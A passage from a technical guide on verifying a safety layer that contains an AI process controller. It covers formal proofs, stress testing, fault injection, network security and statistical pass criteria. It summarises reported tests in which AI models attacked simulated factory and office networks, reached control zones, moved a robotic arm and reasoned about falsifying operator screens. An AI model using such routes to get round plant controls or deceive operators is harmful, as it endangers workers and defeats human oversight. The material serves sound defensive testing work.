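After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for most of a year, through changes of about 40 °C in outdoor temperature. Yokogawa (2023) reports that nobody observed any problems and that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. The two accounts differ on which version of the AI was running. The 2023 announcement describes the AI as robust because the same control model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, while the case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. Until this difference is resolved,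 the whole period cannot be counted as evidence for a single version. Neither account reports tests of the safeguards.

Yokogawa used a similar progression at the Fadhili gas plant. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes simulator tests against a wide range of disturbances, a subsection-by-subsection rollout, and integration with the existing control system that left the interlocks intact. It does not give the length of any stage.

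The case study is undated, so its description of the Yokkaichi AI as still in routine use may not hold in 2026. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that the company's CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents and published without human review, adds that the control function uses the same algorithm as at Yokkaichi and runs inside the controller that executes the ordinary loops. If that is right, the AI shares hardware with any checks programmed into that controller. An operator who buys the function should put the monitor and the fallback in a separate device, and include the actual controller in the hardware-in-the-loop tests.

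## How do testers find failures that ordinary test cases miss?

A worst-case generator sends only the harmful commands its programmers thought of. It can miss failures that need an unlucky combination of events, such as a valve sticking while a controller restarts, or that depend on a forgotten route into the controller. Testers look for these failures in four ways. They use formal proof to check every case that a mathematical description of the layer allows, and automated search to find the worst case in simulations. They also break parts on purpose, which is called fault injection, and try to bypass the layer through security testing.

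### Proving the switching logic

The program that selects what controls the coolant is small enough to check completely. Suppose it has three modes (AI, conventional loop and full cooling) and tracks eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether the heartbeat is present and whether the feed valve is open. That makes 3 × 2⁸ = 768 combinations. A 90-second timer has 91 possible values, which raises the total to 69,888. An ordinary computer can check them all in seconds.

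The software for this is a model checker. It begins with the permitted starting states, applies every possible input, and follows each new state until no new ones appear. If any state breaks a requirement, the checker lists the steps that led there. Engineers call a requirement they have to prove a proof obligation. One for the reactor's switching logic could be:

*Once the monitor has triggered at 94 °C, the AI stays disconnected and full cooling continues until an operator releases the layer.*

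The reactor's specification fails this check because its high-temperature and low-temperature rules can conflict. Suppose the reactor overheats and the feed valve sticks open. Full cooling brings the temperature down to 70 °C, and the low-temperature rule then replaces full cooling with the conventional loop. A tester would probably never try this case, because the layer should have closed the feed long before the reactor got cold.

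Giving full cooling priority would satisfy the obligation without protecting the reactor, because the feed would still run into a cold vessel. A better fix is to measure the feed flow and, if it continues for 30 seconds after the command to close, trip the SIS, which has its own feed valve.

The checker misses this conflict if the engineer who builds its model assumes that valves always obey commands. It can also miss errors in code that the model leaves out. Storing the temperature as a 16-bit number would multiply the 69,888 combinations by 65,536, to about 4.6 billion, so engineers record only whether the temperature is at or above 94 °C. The proof then doesn't cover errors in the code that determines this.

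### Proving a claim about the reactor

A claim that the layer keeps the reactor below the SIS trip depends on heat and coolant as well as logic. The obligation for the plant could be:

*If the monitor reads 94 °C, the reactor is heating by at most 2 °C a minute, and full cooling starts within a minute, the true temperature stays below 104 °C.*

The obligation uses the same allowances as the 94 °C limit. The true temperature may be 95 °C at the trigger, the delay can add as much as 2 °C, and the continued heating depends on the jacket's time constant τ, in minutes.

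peak = 95 + 2 + 0.614τ

A smaller sensor error, a shorter delay or a slower rise can only lower the peak, so this formula covers every case in the obligation. The peak stays below 104 °C if τ is less than 11.4 minutes.

The algebra is certain, but τ is difficult to measure on a running reactor. The formula also assumes that the reaction gives off no extra heat as it gets hotter. Still, the proof replaces a vague worry about the simulator with a number that someone can measure.

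Few plants can be described by one formula. For more complicated ones, engineers can use reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state the modelled plant can reach and checks that none of them is dangerous. The calculation allows for any flow the AI might command from 40 to 120 litres a minute, so the engineers don't need to know how the AI chooses. Zheng and colleagues recommend something similar for systems that use large AI models: proving properties of parts with precise, independently checkable requirements, such as interfaces, rather than trying to prove the whole model correct. Proofs about smaller neural networks do exist. Zheng and colleagues cite an emergency braking system for which researchers verified a trained controller together with a model of the plant. Those results also hold only for the inputs and plant model that the researchers assumed.

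Engineers can divide a long proof into contracts, each stating what a part assumes and guarantees. The thermometer guarantees a reading within 1 °C, the monitor guarantees a decision within 20 seconds of receiving such a reading, and the coolant valve guarantees to open within another 40 seconds. Together these meet the one-minute limit. If a site test then shows that the valve is slower, the proof no longer applies to the plant, even though its reasoning is correct.

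### Searching for the worst case

Automated search starts by giving each simulated run a score. For overheating, the score is the smallest gap between the reactor temperature T and the SIS trip point at any time in the run:

margin = minimum over time of (105 °C − T)

A negative margin means the reactor passed the trip point. A program called an optimiser searches for the lowest margin by varying the AI's commands, the disturbances and the delays. It might begin with a few hundred random runs, keep those with the lowest margins, change them slightly and run them again. It stops when the margin falls below zero or the computing time runs out.

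The results below are for the simplified reactor with a jacket time constant of 10 minutes. The monitor triggers at 94 °C and reads one degree low. The step and hourly checks are off, so the monitor is the only check running. In every run the AI cuts the flow from 80 to 40 litres a minute, and any extra reaction heat begins when the monitor triggers. The simulation does not include any benefit from closing the feed.

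| Temperature before the cut | Extra reaction heat | Delay before full cooling | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | None | 0.5 minutes | 5.0 °C |
| 80 °C | None | 1 minute | 4.1 °C |
| 80 °C | 10% | 1 minute | 0.9 °C |
| 72 °C | 10% | 1 minute | −0.1 °C |
| 72 °C | 10% | 1.5 minutes | −1.2 °C |

In the fourth run, the delay is within the specification, and the AI cools the reactor to 72 °C before cutting the flow. The longer climb to 94 °C gives the jacket more time to respond to the cut, so the reactor is heating faster when the monitor triggers. Few people would test an overheating monitor by cooling the reactor first. Lowering the limit to 92 °C would restore a margin of about 2 °C in that run.

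A search finds only the failures that its score measures. Suppose the step and hourly checks are on again, but a programmer has made the hourly total reset on the hour. The AI can make three cuts of 5 litres a minute just before ten o'clock and three more just after. The flow then changes by 30 litres a minute within six minutes, twice what the specification allows in an hour. The monitor still detects the overheating in time and the temperature margin stays positive, so a search that scores only temperature finds no failure. Each requirement therefore needs its own margin. For the hourly check, the margin could be 15 litres a minute minus the largest change in any 60 minutes, which is −15 here.

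Optimisers also do badly with faults that depend on exact timing. Suppose a fault appears only if the PLC restarts within a particular 0.05 seconds of a one-hour run. Random restarts would trigger it about once in 72,000 runs, and the margin doesn't show how close a restart came. Reading the code or proving the logic correct is a better way to find such a fault.

Real incidents are a useful starting point for a search. Zheng and colleagues describe SAFE, a system for testing self-driving cars. It uses an AI model to turn accident reports into structured crash descriptions, then builds simulator scenarios from them. A similar tool could work from reports of runaway reactions, provided an engineer checks each scenario. Testers need to repeat any failure the search finds on the hardware-in-the-loop bench, because an optimiser can easily find failures that occur only because of mistakes in the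 simulator.

### Adaptive stress testing and failed searches

An unrestricted optimiser tends to push every input to its extreme, and the plant's engineers may object that those conditions would never occur. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely path to a failure. The testing software builds each run one step at a time, choosing disturbances such as sensor noise or a network delay at each step. It loses points for improbable choices and, if the run ends without a failure, loses more points the further the reactor was from failing. Over many runs, a learning algorithm finds the choices that lose the fewest points.

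Suppose bursts of reaction heat follow a normal distribution, and adaptive stress testing gives a burst z standard deviations above the average a penalty of z²/2 points. One burst of four standard deviations gets 8 points, while four bursts in a row of 1.5 standard deviations get 4.5 together. The 3.5-point difference means the four small bursts are about 33 times as likely (e³·⁵). If both patterns overheat the reactor, the method would rank the four above the single large one, even though an engineer would not have called any of the small bursts a fault.

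The calculation treats the bursts as independent. If they all come from one bad batch of feed, four in a row are even more likely. The AI's commands are harder to score because nobody can say how probable a given harmful command is. Testers can deduct points for the delays and disturbances but let the software choose any command without a penalty.

A search that finds no failure does not by itself prove that none exists. The optimiser may have focused on the wrong kind of run, or the simulator may leave out whatever would have caused a failure. Testers also cannot calculate a failure rate from 10,000 clean runs, because the optimiser's runs are not a random sample of what the plant will experience.

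Testers can find out how good a search is by planting defects. They might set the hourly total to reset on the hour, or lengthen the delay to three minutes, then have colleagues who don't know about the changes run the search. If the search misses the planted defects, finding none in the real layer is very weak evidence that it has none.

Testers should also record what the runs covered. Zheng and colleagues note that activating more of a neural network's units does not necessarily expose more faults. They prefer to count the hazards and state changes that the tests reached, and to focus on conditions near the limits. For the reactor, that would mean runs at temperatures near 94 °C and jacket time constants near 11.4 minutes.

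### Breaking parts on purpose

Even if its logic is right, the containment layer may fail when one of its parts does. Testers check for this with fault injection, mostly on the hardware-in-the-loop bench, and write down the expected response before each test. A compact set of tests for the reactor could look like this.

| Fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The monitor's thermometer freezes at 93 °C | A second thermometer reaches 94 °C and triggers full cooling |
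| A command to cut cooling arrives ten minutes late | The layer rejects it as too old and logs it |
| The AI server's clock jumps back an hour | The layer rejects the wrongly dated commands, and its own timers keep counting |
| The coolant valve sticks during a takeover | The flow meter shows the shortfall, and the layer opens the emergency coolant valve |
| The conventional loop stops while the AI is in control | The layer disconnects the AI, closes the feed and goes to full cooling |
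| The PLC restarts five seconds into a takeover | Full cooling continues, and the AI is still disconnected afterwards |
| The thermometer freezes and the AI's heartbeat stops | Full cooling takes priority over the smooth transfer once the second thermometer reaches 94 °C |

A frozen thermometer keeps sending new messages with the same number, so a check on the age of the reading doesn't detect it. Adding a second thermometer allows an alarm to sound when the two differ by 3 °C, since two healthy ones could differ by 2 °C. But if the first thermometer freezes at 93 °C, the alarm won't sound until the reactor reaches 96 °C, when the whole safety margin has gone. A tester who froze the reading at 80 °C would miss this problem because the alarm would sound at 83 °C. Acting on the higher of the two readings solves the problem but causes more false takeovers.

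The restart test checks that restarting the PLC doesn't erase its record that the monitor has triggered. If the programmer stores that record in memory that a restart clears, the AI may be back in control when the PLC comes up again. A model checker misses this simple mistake if its model doesn't include restarts.

Pairs of faults quickly become too many to test by hand. The first six faults make 15 pairs, or 30 if the order matters, and trying ten intervals between the two faults gives 300 tests. At 20 minutes each, the tests would take 100 hours on the bench, because real controllers cannot run faster than real time. Testers can reasonably search the pairs in simulation first and take the worst ones to the bench. Pairs with a common cause, such as failures of a monitor and a flow meter that share a power supply, should go to the bench whatever the simulation predicts.

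Testers should inject faults from outside the PLC program where they can, by pulling a cable or feeding in a false signal. If they edit the program to imitate a fault, they are testing a different program from the one the plant will run.

### Finding every route to the controller

Proof, search and fault injection examine what happens to a command that reaches the layer, but security testing must also cover commands that bypass it. Under the IEC 62443 series, the main standards for industrial security, operators divide their networks into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (controlled connections between zones). Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that operators allow only communication they have explicitly approved.

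For the reactor, the AI's server, the PLC, the monitor and the SIS would each be in a separate zone. One conduit would carry setpoint requests from the AI to the PLC, and another would carry measurements out. No conduit would run from the AI to the monitor or the SIS.

Installed networks do not always match the drawings, so the team also needs an inventory of every route that can write to a controller.

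| Route | What testers should confirm |
|---|---|
| The AI's gateway | It can change the coolant setpoint and nothing else |
| Operator screens and the supervisory system | The AI's server cannot reach them |
| Engineering workstation | It cannot load a program while the PLC's key switch is in "Run" |
| Supplier's remote access | It stays off outside agreed sessions |
| Backup system | It cannot restore an old program without approval |

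Testers need more than a list of network addresses. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation, an industrial equipment maker, tells Food Engineering that operators need to know the firmware, software, accounts, privileges and settings of every device. An account with write permission is a route into a device even if nobody has used it for years.

Testing the forbidden routes is fairly simple. From the AI's server, testers try to reach each device that should be out of bounds and check that the network blocks and logs the attempt. They should spend more time on the authorised route, because a firewall lets its traffic through by design. They need to show that the AI's account cannot alter the limits or load a program, and that the gateway rejects malformed messages without crashing. They should also make an unexpected but permitted change and see whether anyone notices, since Blocker warns that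 such changes can indicate a compromised system even when they come from an authenticated account. NSA guidance for national security and defence systems, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, similarly assumes that attackers may already be inside the network, so the system has to keep verifying users, devices and communications.

NIST is revising its guide to OT security, but its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) does not recommend any test of an AI or of a layer around one. The January call proposes "new or expanded guidance" on a list of technologies that includes AI and machine learning, and invites the public to suggest which of them to highlight. An operator should look for a fuller draft before settling a test plan, and should not cite the call as guidance.

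### The Booz Allen tests

In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary findings from tests of AI models against industrial equipment. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the firm used two advanced models in an isolated Virginia laboratory that imitated a factory. The network had corporate, intermediate and production zones, with real PLCs, operator screens, a motor and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or technical documents.

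The models achieved all eight attack objectives. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it. The models mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, as a skilled engineer might have, but worked much faster.

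The inventory of routes should include live connections. In one case, a single gateway in the supervisory system held authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. A network diagram could show that gateway as one box, which would hide the 14 write routes. The model also reasoned that it could send commands from the gateway while falsifying the operators' screens. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* cautions that the model inferred this ability and that the tests did not show a real operator being deceived.

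Firewalls, network separation and endpoint protection delayed or stopped some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local-control setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models looked for a different method or route.

The results are weaker evidence than eight out of eight suggests. Booz Allen has not named the models, and it chose both the objectives and the environment. People approved every exploit and every action with a possible physical effect, so they could have stopped clumsy or dangerous steps that an unsupervised model would have taken. Eurasia Review says independent replication is needed to establish how widely the results apply. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the firm's industrial security services and this same laboratory.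 The models had also been told to attack, unlike an AI that adjusts coolant.

### Is ordinary industrial security enough?

Some people in the industry think AI changes little. Reynolds says operators who follow IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI", and Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation says AI does not fundamentally change how to manage cybersecurity. The default passwords in Booz Allen's tests support this view, because the advice to change them is very old.

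Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes a study in which the security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated industrial systems, using information that Frenos supplied. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, although models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos recommended familiar defences, such as stronger network separation and restricted remote access.

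Reynolds's argument, however, is about an AI that tries to communicate outside its zone. An AI with live control is allowed to write to the PLC, and a firewall does not check whether a setpoint is sensible. IEC 62443 is therefore a good way to keep the AI on its authorised route, but the containment layer has to check what the AI sends along that route.

Newer evidence also suggests that capable agents do more than try old passwords quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a simulated office network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, devising new techniques along the way. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and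 cost $168.

The test network was not an industrial one, and the conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no security staff were there to respond. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A mistake in AISI's own router also let the models reach internal services more easily than intended. That mistake may be the most useful finding for a plant operator, because it remained even though specialists had helped build the network and reviewed its security architecture, and an ordinary factory is unlikely to have fewer such errors.

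National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies advise designing controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Their examples of a control incident include an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation, but they exclude actions where an attacker planted the instruction. Although that distinction is useful to an investigator, the containment layer has to block the same harmful command in both cases.

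The established controls still seem right, but the usual tests of them seem too easy. If an intruder can get from the perimeter to the control zone in 16 minutes, waiting for someone to read an alarm and phone a colleague is too slow, so testers should check that the layer disconnects the AI automatically. Security results also go out of date. A network that had withstood GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed its tests just before the next models broke in, so the team should repeat the tests when markedly more capable models appear, even if nothing at the plant has changed.

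The tests should include a capable agent. On an isolated copy of the control network, testers would give it the AI's account and network position and ask it to change the coolant flow without passing the containment layer's checks. A person would approve any physical action. Any route that works is a failure of the layer, and if that route is missing from the inventory, the inventory is incomplete too. If the agent refuses because of its developer's safeguards, the team learns nothing about the network. If it tries and finds no route, the team learns only slightly more, because the agent may have missed one. Testers should therefore leave a known gap in the copy and see whether the agent finds it.

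## What results count as a pass?

Before testing the containment layer, the team has to decide which response times, fault reports and results from thousands of simulated takeovers would justify giving the AI live control. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. An explicit claim would be "full cooling starts within 60 seconds of the monitor reading 94 °C" rather than "the layer is safe."

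### Criteria that allow no exceptions

Three of the reactor's requirements have no acceptable failure rate.

The first criterion is the time budget, which requires full cooling to start within 60 seconds in every test. If one response takes 95 seconds, the system fails even if the average is 40, because that single delay could trip the SIS.

The layer must also reach a safe state after every fault on the team's list. If a PLC restart puts the AI back in control during a takeover, another restart will probably do the same, so a pass rate of six out of seven fault tests does not measure how safe the layer is.

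Finally, testers must find no write route that is missing from the inventory. An intruder needs only one and can use it every time.

The team should not average these results into a score, because a fast response cannot make up for an open route that lets the AI bypass the containment layer. Two of the other criteria are statistical, namely the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and the number of needless takeovers. The rest concern the operators, who must notice a problem and take over in time.

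### Why the criteria come before the tests

A team that can retry a test without limit will eventually pass it. Suppose the pass mark is 299 simulated demands without a failure. A layer with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 has a 5% chance of passing. If the team may start again after each failure without repairing anything, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 64%. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, make the same point about a nuclear protection system.

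Testers also have to define failure before the test starts. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a sensor in a chemical reactor that reports a brief, false temperature spike. If the safety function doesn't respond, no harm results, because the temperature never actually rose. This should still count as a failure, because the layer received a reading that required action and did not act, but an engineer who saw it halfway through a test would be tempted to leave it out.

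### How many demands without a failure?

Let p be the layer's PFD. The chance that it handles one demand correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a layer that only just misses the target to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level C, that chance must be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and rounding up to a whole number, gives the length of the test:

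n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.95 and p = 0.01, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the test needs 299 demands. The bench times below assume that each demand takes 20 minutes and that the test runs day and night.

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands without failure (95%) | Time on the bench | Time on the live plant at 10 demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 100 hours | 30 years |
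| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6 weeks | 300 years |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 14 months | 3,000 years |

Thirty years is longer than most operators would keep the same AI, so nearly all of the evidence has to come from simulated demands, preferably with the real controllers attached. For example, the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a PFD of 0.001, according to Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. The formula requires 4,603 demands for that PFD at 99% confidence.

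Good layers can also fail the test. A layer with a PFD of 0.001, ten times better than the target, still fails the 299-demand test about one time in four. A layer needs a PFD of about 0.00017, nearly 60 times better than the target, to have a 95% chance of passing. Allowing one failure lengthens the test to 473 demands and reduces the first layer's chance of failing to 8%. Allowing a failure is statistically sound, but Littlewood and Wright write that a regulator would refuse because a safety system should not go into service with a known fault, even if its test results meet the target.

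After a pass at 95% confidence, the true PFD could still be higher than 0.01, and the bound doesn't show how much higher. Littlewood and Wright prefer a forecast, which is more useful to a plant manager than a confidence bound. If an assessor starts by treating every PFD as equally likely, the chance of no failure in the next m demands after n clean ones is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 299 clean demands, the reactor's layer therefore has a 97% chance of getting through the next year's ten demands without failure, and a 75% chance for the next hundred.

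### Where testing runs out

For a function that works continuously, the test is measured in failure-free hours. If dangerous failures occur randomly at a rate λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and setting this to 5% gives t = 3.0 / λ. Testing against a target of 0.0000001 dangerous failures an hour therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years. With a hundred copies running in parallel, it would still take 34 years.

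Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that if a system has run for some period without failing, an observer with no other evidence should give it only an even chance of lasting as long again. Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. After 40 failures in one command and control system analysed in the paper, the time spent on testing was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

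Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years of testing on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 of them. They also extrapolate the rate at which debugging improved six experimental programs. Even if that trend held, finding the last fault that must be removed to meet the limit would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

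These arguments are sound, but they concern targets far stricter than the containment layer's 0.01. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. In their example, reducing the inputs from ten a second to one a month, with each test still taking a tenth of a second, cuts the testing time from over a million years to 16 days. They call this optimistic, because slower systems usually need longer for each test. A layer with ten demands a year is slow in this sense, and testing it is still practical at 20 minutes a demand.

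The arguments do apply to the plant as a whole. Nobody can test directly for a rate of one accident in 100,000 years, so that figure has to come from combining the evidence for separate layers.

### Can other evidence replace some of the tests?

Proof with a model checker covers cases in the switching logic that a random sample would almost never contain. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. In 1993 they thought that no real problem was yet small and well understood enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. That seems too severe for logic with 69,888 combinations, but their second objection still holds, so proof can replace sampling for the logic but not for the thermometer or the valve.

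*Conservative Bayesian inference.* A Bayesian assessor expresses prior belief about the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as a probability distribution and updates it with the test results. Few people could justify every detail of that distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior distribution that fits. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) developed a version for self-driving cars, because it would take an infeasible number of miles to demonstrate safety by road tests alone.

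In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor's statement includes an engineering goal and a prior confidence that the developers met it. Suppose the reactor's assessor is 90% confident, before the test, that the layer's PFD is 0.001 or better. The least favourable distribution puts that 90% at exactly 0.001 and the remaining 10% just above 0.01, where an unacceptable layer is most likely to survive the test. After n clean demands, the assessor's confidence that the PFD is no worse than 0.01 is at least

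0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

| Prior confidence in a PFD of 0.001 | Clean demands for 95% confidence in 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 50% | 326 |

The first row looks favourable, but the last is worse than having no prior at all, so any dispute will be about where the 90% came from. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for estimating this kind of prior. If a supplier's last n projects all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%, but only if the ninth project resembles the others, and a first containment layer around an AI probably doesn't. If the 90% rests on simulator runs, the assessor must not count the same runs again towards the 83 demands.

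A result is also conservative only for a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable distribution depends on the claim. The table uses the worst distribution for a claim about the PFD, and the assessor would have to work out a different one for a claim about surviving the next hundred demands.

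With *importance sampling*, testers can make a rare condition common in the simulator and correct for it afterwards. Suppose the coolant valve is dangerously slow in one demand out of 10,000. The testers make it slow in 500 of 1,000 runs, and 100 of those 500 fail. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of a slow valve divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated PFD from this cause is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.00002. Ordinary random runs would show one such failure in 50,000 on average.

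The method works only if the testers know the real frequency. They might know it for a valve with maintenance records, but nobody knows it for a harmful command from an AI. The method also measures a weakness the testers already suspect, so failures with other causes get no extra attention.

Demonstrating a PFD of 0.000001 for a single system takes about three million clean demands. Demonstrating a PFD of 0.01 for each of three layers takes only 299 clean demands per layer, and their combined PFD is also 0.000001 if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that testers cannot confirm this independence. They imagine program versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. They also cite an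 experiment in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every design. A very fast temperature rise, for example, would be difficult for both the containment layer and the SIS.

This is still the best of the four options for the reactor, because a relief valve shares no software with anything. But the team has to make the case for independence by comparing designs, sensors and power supplies, and testing can only support that case. To show directly that the containment layer and the SIS fail together on fewer than one demand in 10,000, the team would have to test them together on 29,956 demands.

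### What is a representative demand when the AI chooses?

The formula assumes that the test demands resemble the real ones. Bishop and Povyakalo list this first among the assumptions that IEC 61508 states for such tests, which also include independent runs and a reliable way to detect every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs be identical, "not merely similar". Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode in which its safety function does not work. If the input that switches this mode on never appears in the operating records but occasionally occurs in the new application, a long history without failures is worthless as evidence that the program will be safe there.

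At Sizewell B, the demands come from events such as burst pipes, which do not change when someone updates the software. On the reactor, the AI produces many of the demands itself. Suppose that 9 of the 299 test demands involve overcooling, the same share that the current AI produces, and that a new version's strategy raises that share to 30%. Passing those nine tests is weak evidence, because a layer that missed 28% of overcooling demands would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. Although the layer has not changed, the PFD that the old test supports is now 0.30 × 0.28, or about 0.085, more than eight times the target.

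Bishop and Povyakalo suggest adding tests for the rare classes. In their example, a shift towards a class with only 6 tests out of 3,000 raised the bound from 0.001 to 0.04, and 300 extra tests of that class lowered it to about 0.002. The reactor's team could require 299 demands without a failure in every class. The bound of 0.01 then holds for any mix of those classes, so a new AI version can change the proportions without invalidating the test.

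A new version of the AI can still invalidate the test by producing a kind of demand the team didn't list, or harder cases within a listed class. The team should therefore compare each new version's commands in shadow mode with the test sample before relying on the old result. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), on self-driving vehicles, warns that blindly reusing old evidence leads to overconfidence, while discarding all of it wastes information. Changes in the plant can also invalidate the test. In the simulations of *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), changes to a system, including wear, broke the assumptions of a safety shield around a learned controller and led to collisions.

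Independence is just as easy to lose. If all 299 runs start from the same reactor state with the same jacket model, they are closer to one test repeated 299 times. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic. In the extreme case of their model, every outcome copies the one before, so any number of clean tests gives no more evidence than one. The team should restart the equipment and draw new conditions at random for each demand. Restarting hides faults that build up over weeks of running, so the plan should also include at least one long run without a restart.

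### Needless takeovers and operator drills

A layer could pass all the tests described so far by taking over constantly, so the team also needs a limit on needless takeovers, meaning those in which the reactor would have stayed safe anyway. With a limit of one a month, the continuous formula requires 91 days without a needless takeover, or 144 days if one is allowed. BSI's *Reliability testing compliance tests for constant failure rate and constant failure intensity* sets out several test plans the team could use, including sequential plans, which can stop early when the results are clearly good or bad.

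The team should first count needless takeovers in shadow mode, where the plant is real but a false alarm has no effect on it. That count will probably be too low, because needless takeovers become more likely once the AI is in control and operates closer to 94 °C, so the team should count again during the live trial.

The human criterion applies when the monitor has failed and the AI sends its worst command. Full cooling must start by 98 °C to avoid an SIS trip, which leaves nine minutes from 80 °C. If an alarm on a separate sensor sounds at 86 °C, six minutes remain. Keeping one minute in reserve gives the operator five minutes to notice the alarm, disconnect the AI and confirm on the flow meter that full cooling has started.

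Drills on a training simulator can test how operators respond. If 20 operators each succeed once, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10% at the same confidence takes 29 drills without a failure, and below 5% takes 59. People react faster when they expect a test, so the drills should be unannounced and include night shifts. The team should require a pass before going live, but leave the operator out of the calculation of probability of failure on demand (PFD).

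### After a failed test

Suppose the layer fails on demand 150 because the hourly limit on setpoint changes resets on the hour. The engineers repair it, but they should not resume at demand 151.

The testers first look for related faults, because whoever misunderstood one timer may also have misunderstood the heartbeat timer or the age check on sensor readings. They then repeat every no-exception test, because a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright admit that their mathematics leaves this possibility out.

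The team then tests the repaired layer on a fresh sample of demands, because rerunning the old 299 would show only that the layer now handles those 299. Littlewood and Wright show that the intuitive rule of repeating a test of the same length, as if the layer were new, is not always cautious, because an early failure is evidence of poor quality. They calculate how many further demands the repaired system must handle without failure, which depends on what the team wants to claim. For the reactor's 299-demand test, their method gives these figures.

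| First failure on demand | Further clean demands to bound the PFD at 0.01 | Further clean demands to restore the forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 472 | 604 |
| 150 | 323 | 455 |
| 299 | 174 | 306 |

If a layer fails on the last demand, the bound makes its second test easier than its first. The forecast always makes the second test harder, which is why Littlewood and Wright recommend it for safety-critical systems. Both columns give credit for demands that the unrepaired layer handled, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. A simple rule that meets this requirement and covers every row of the table is to double the original number of demands after a first failure, add ten, and use only fresh demands. The 299-demand test would then need 608. After a second failure,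 the team should ask whether the design is worth repairing.

### An acceptance table for the reactor

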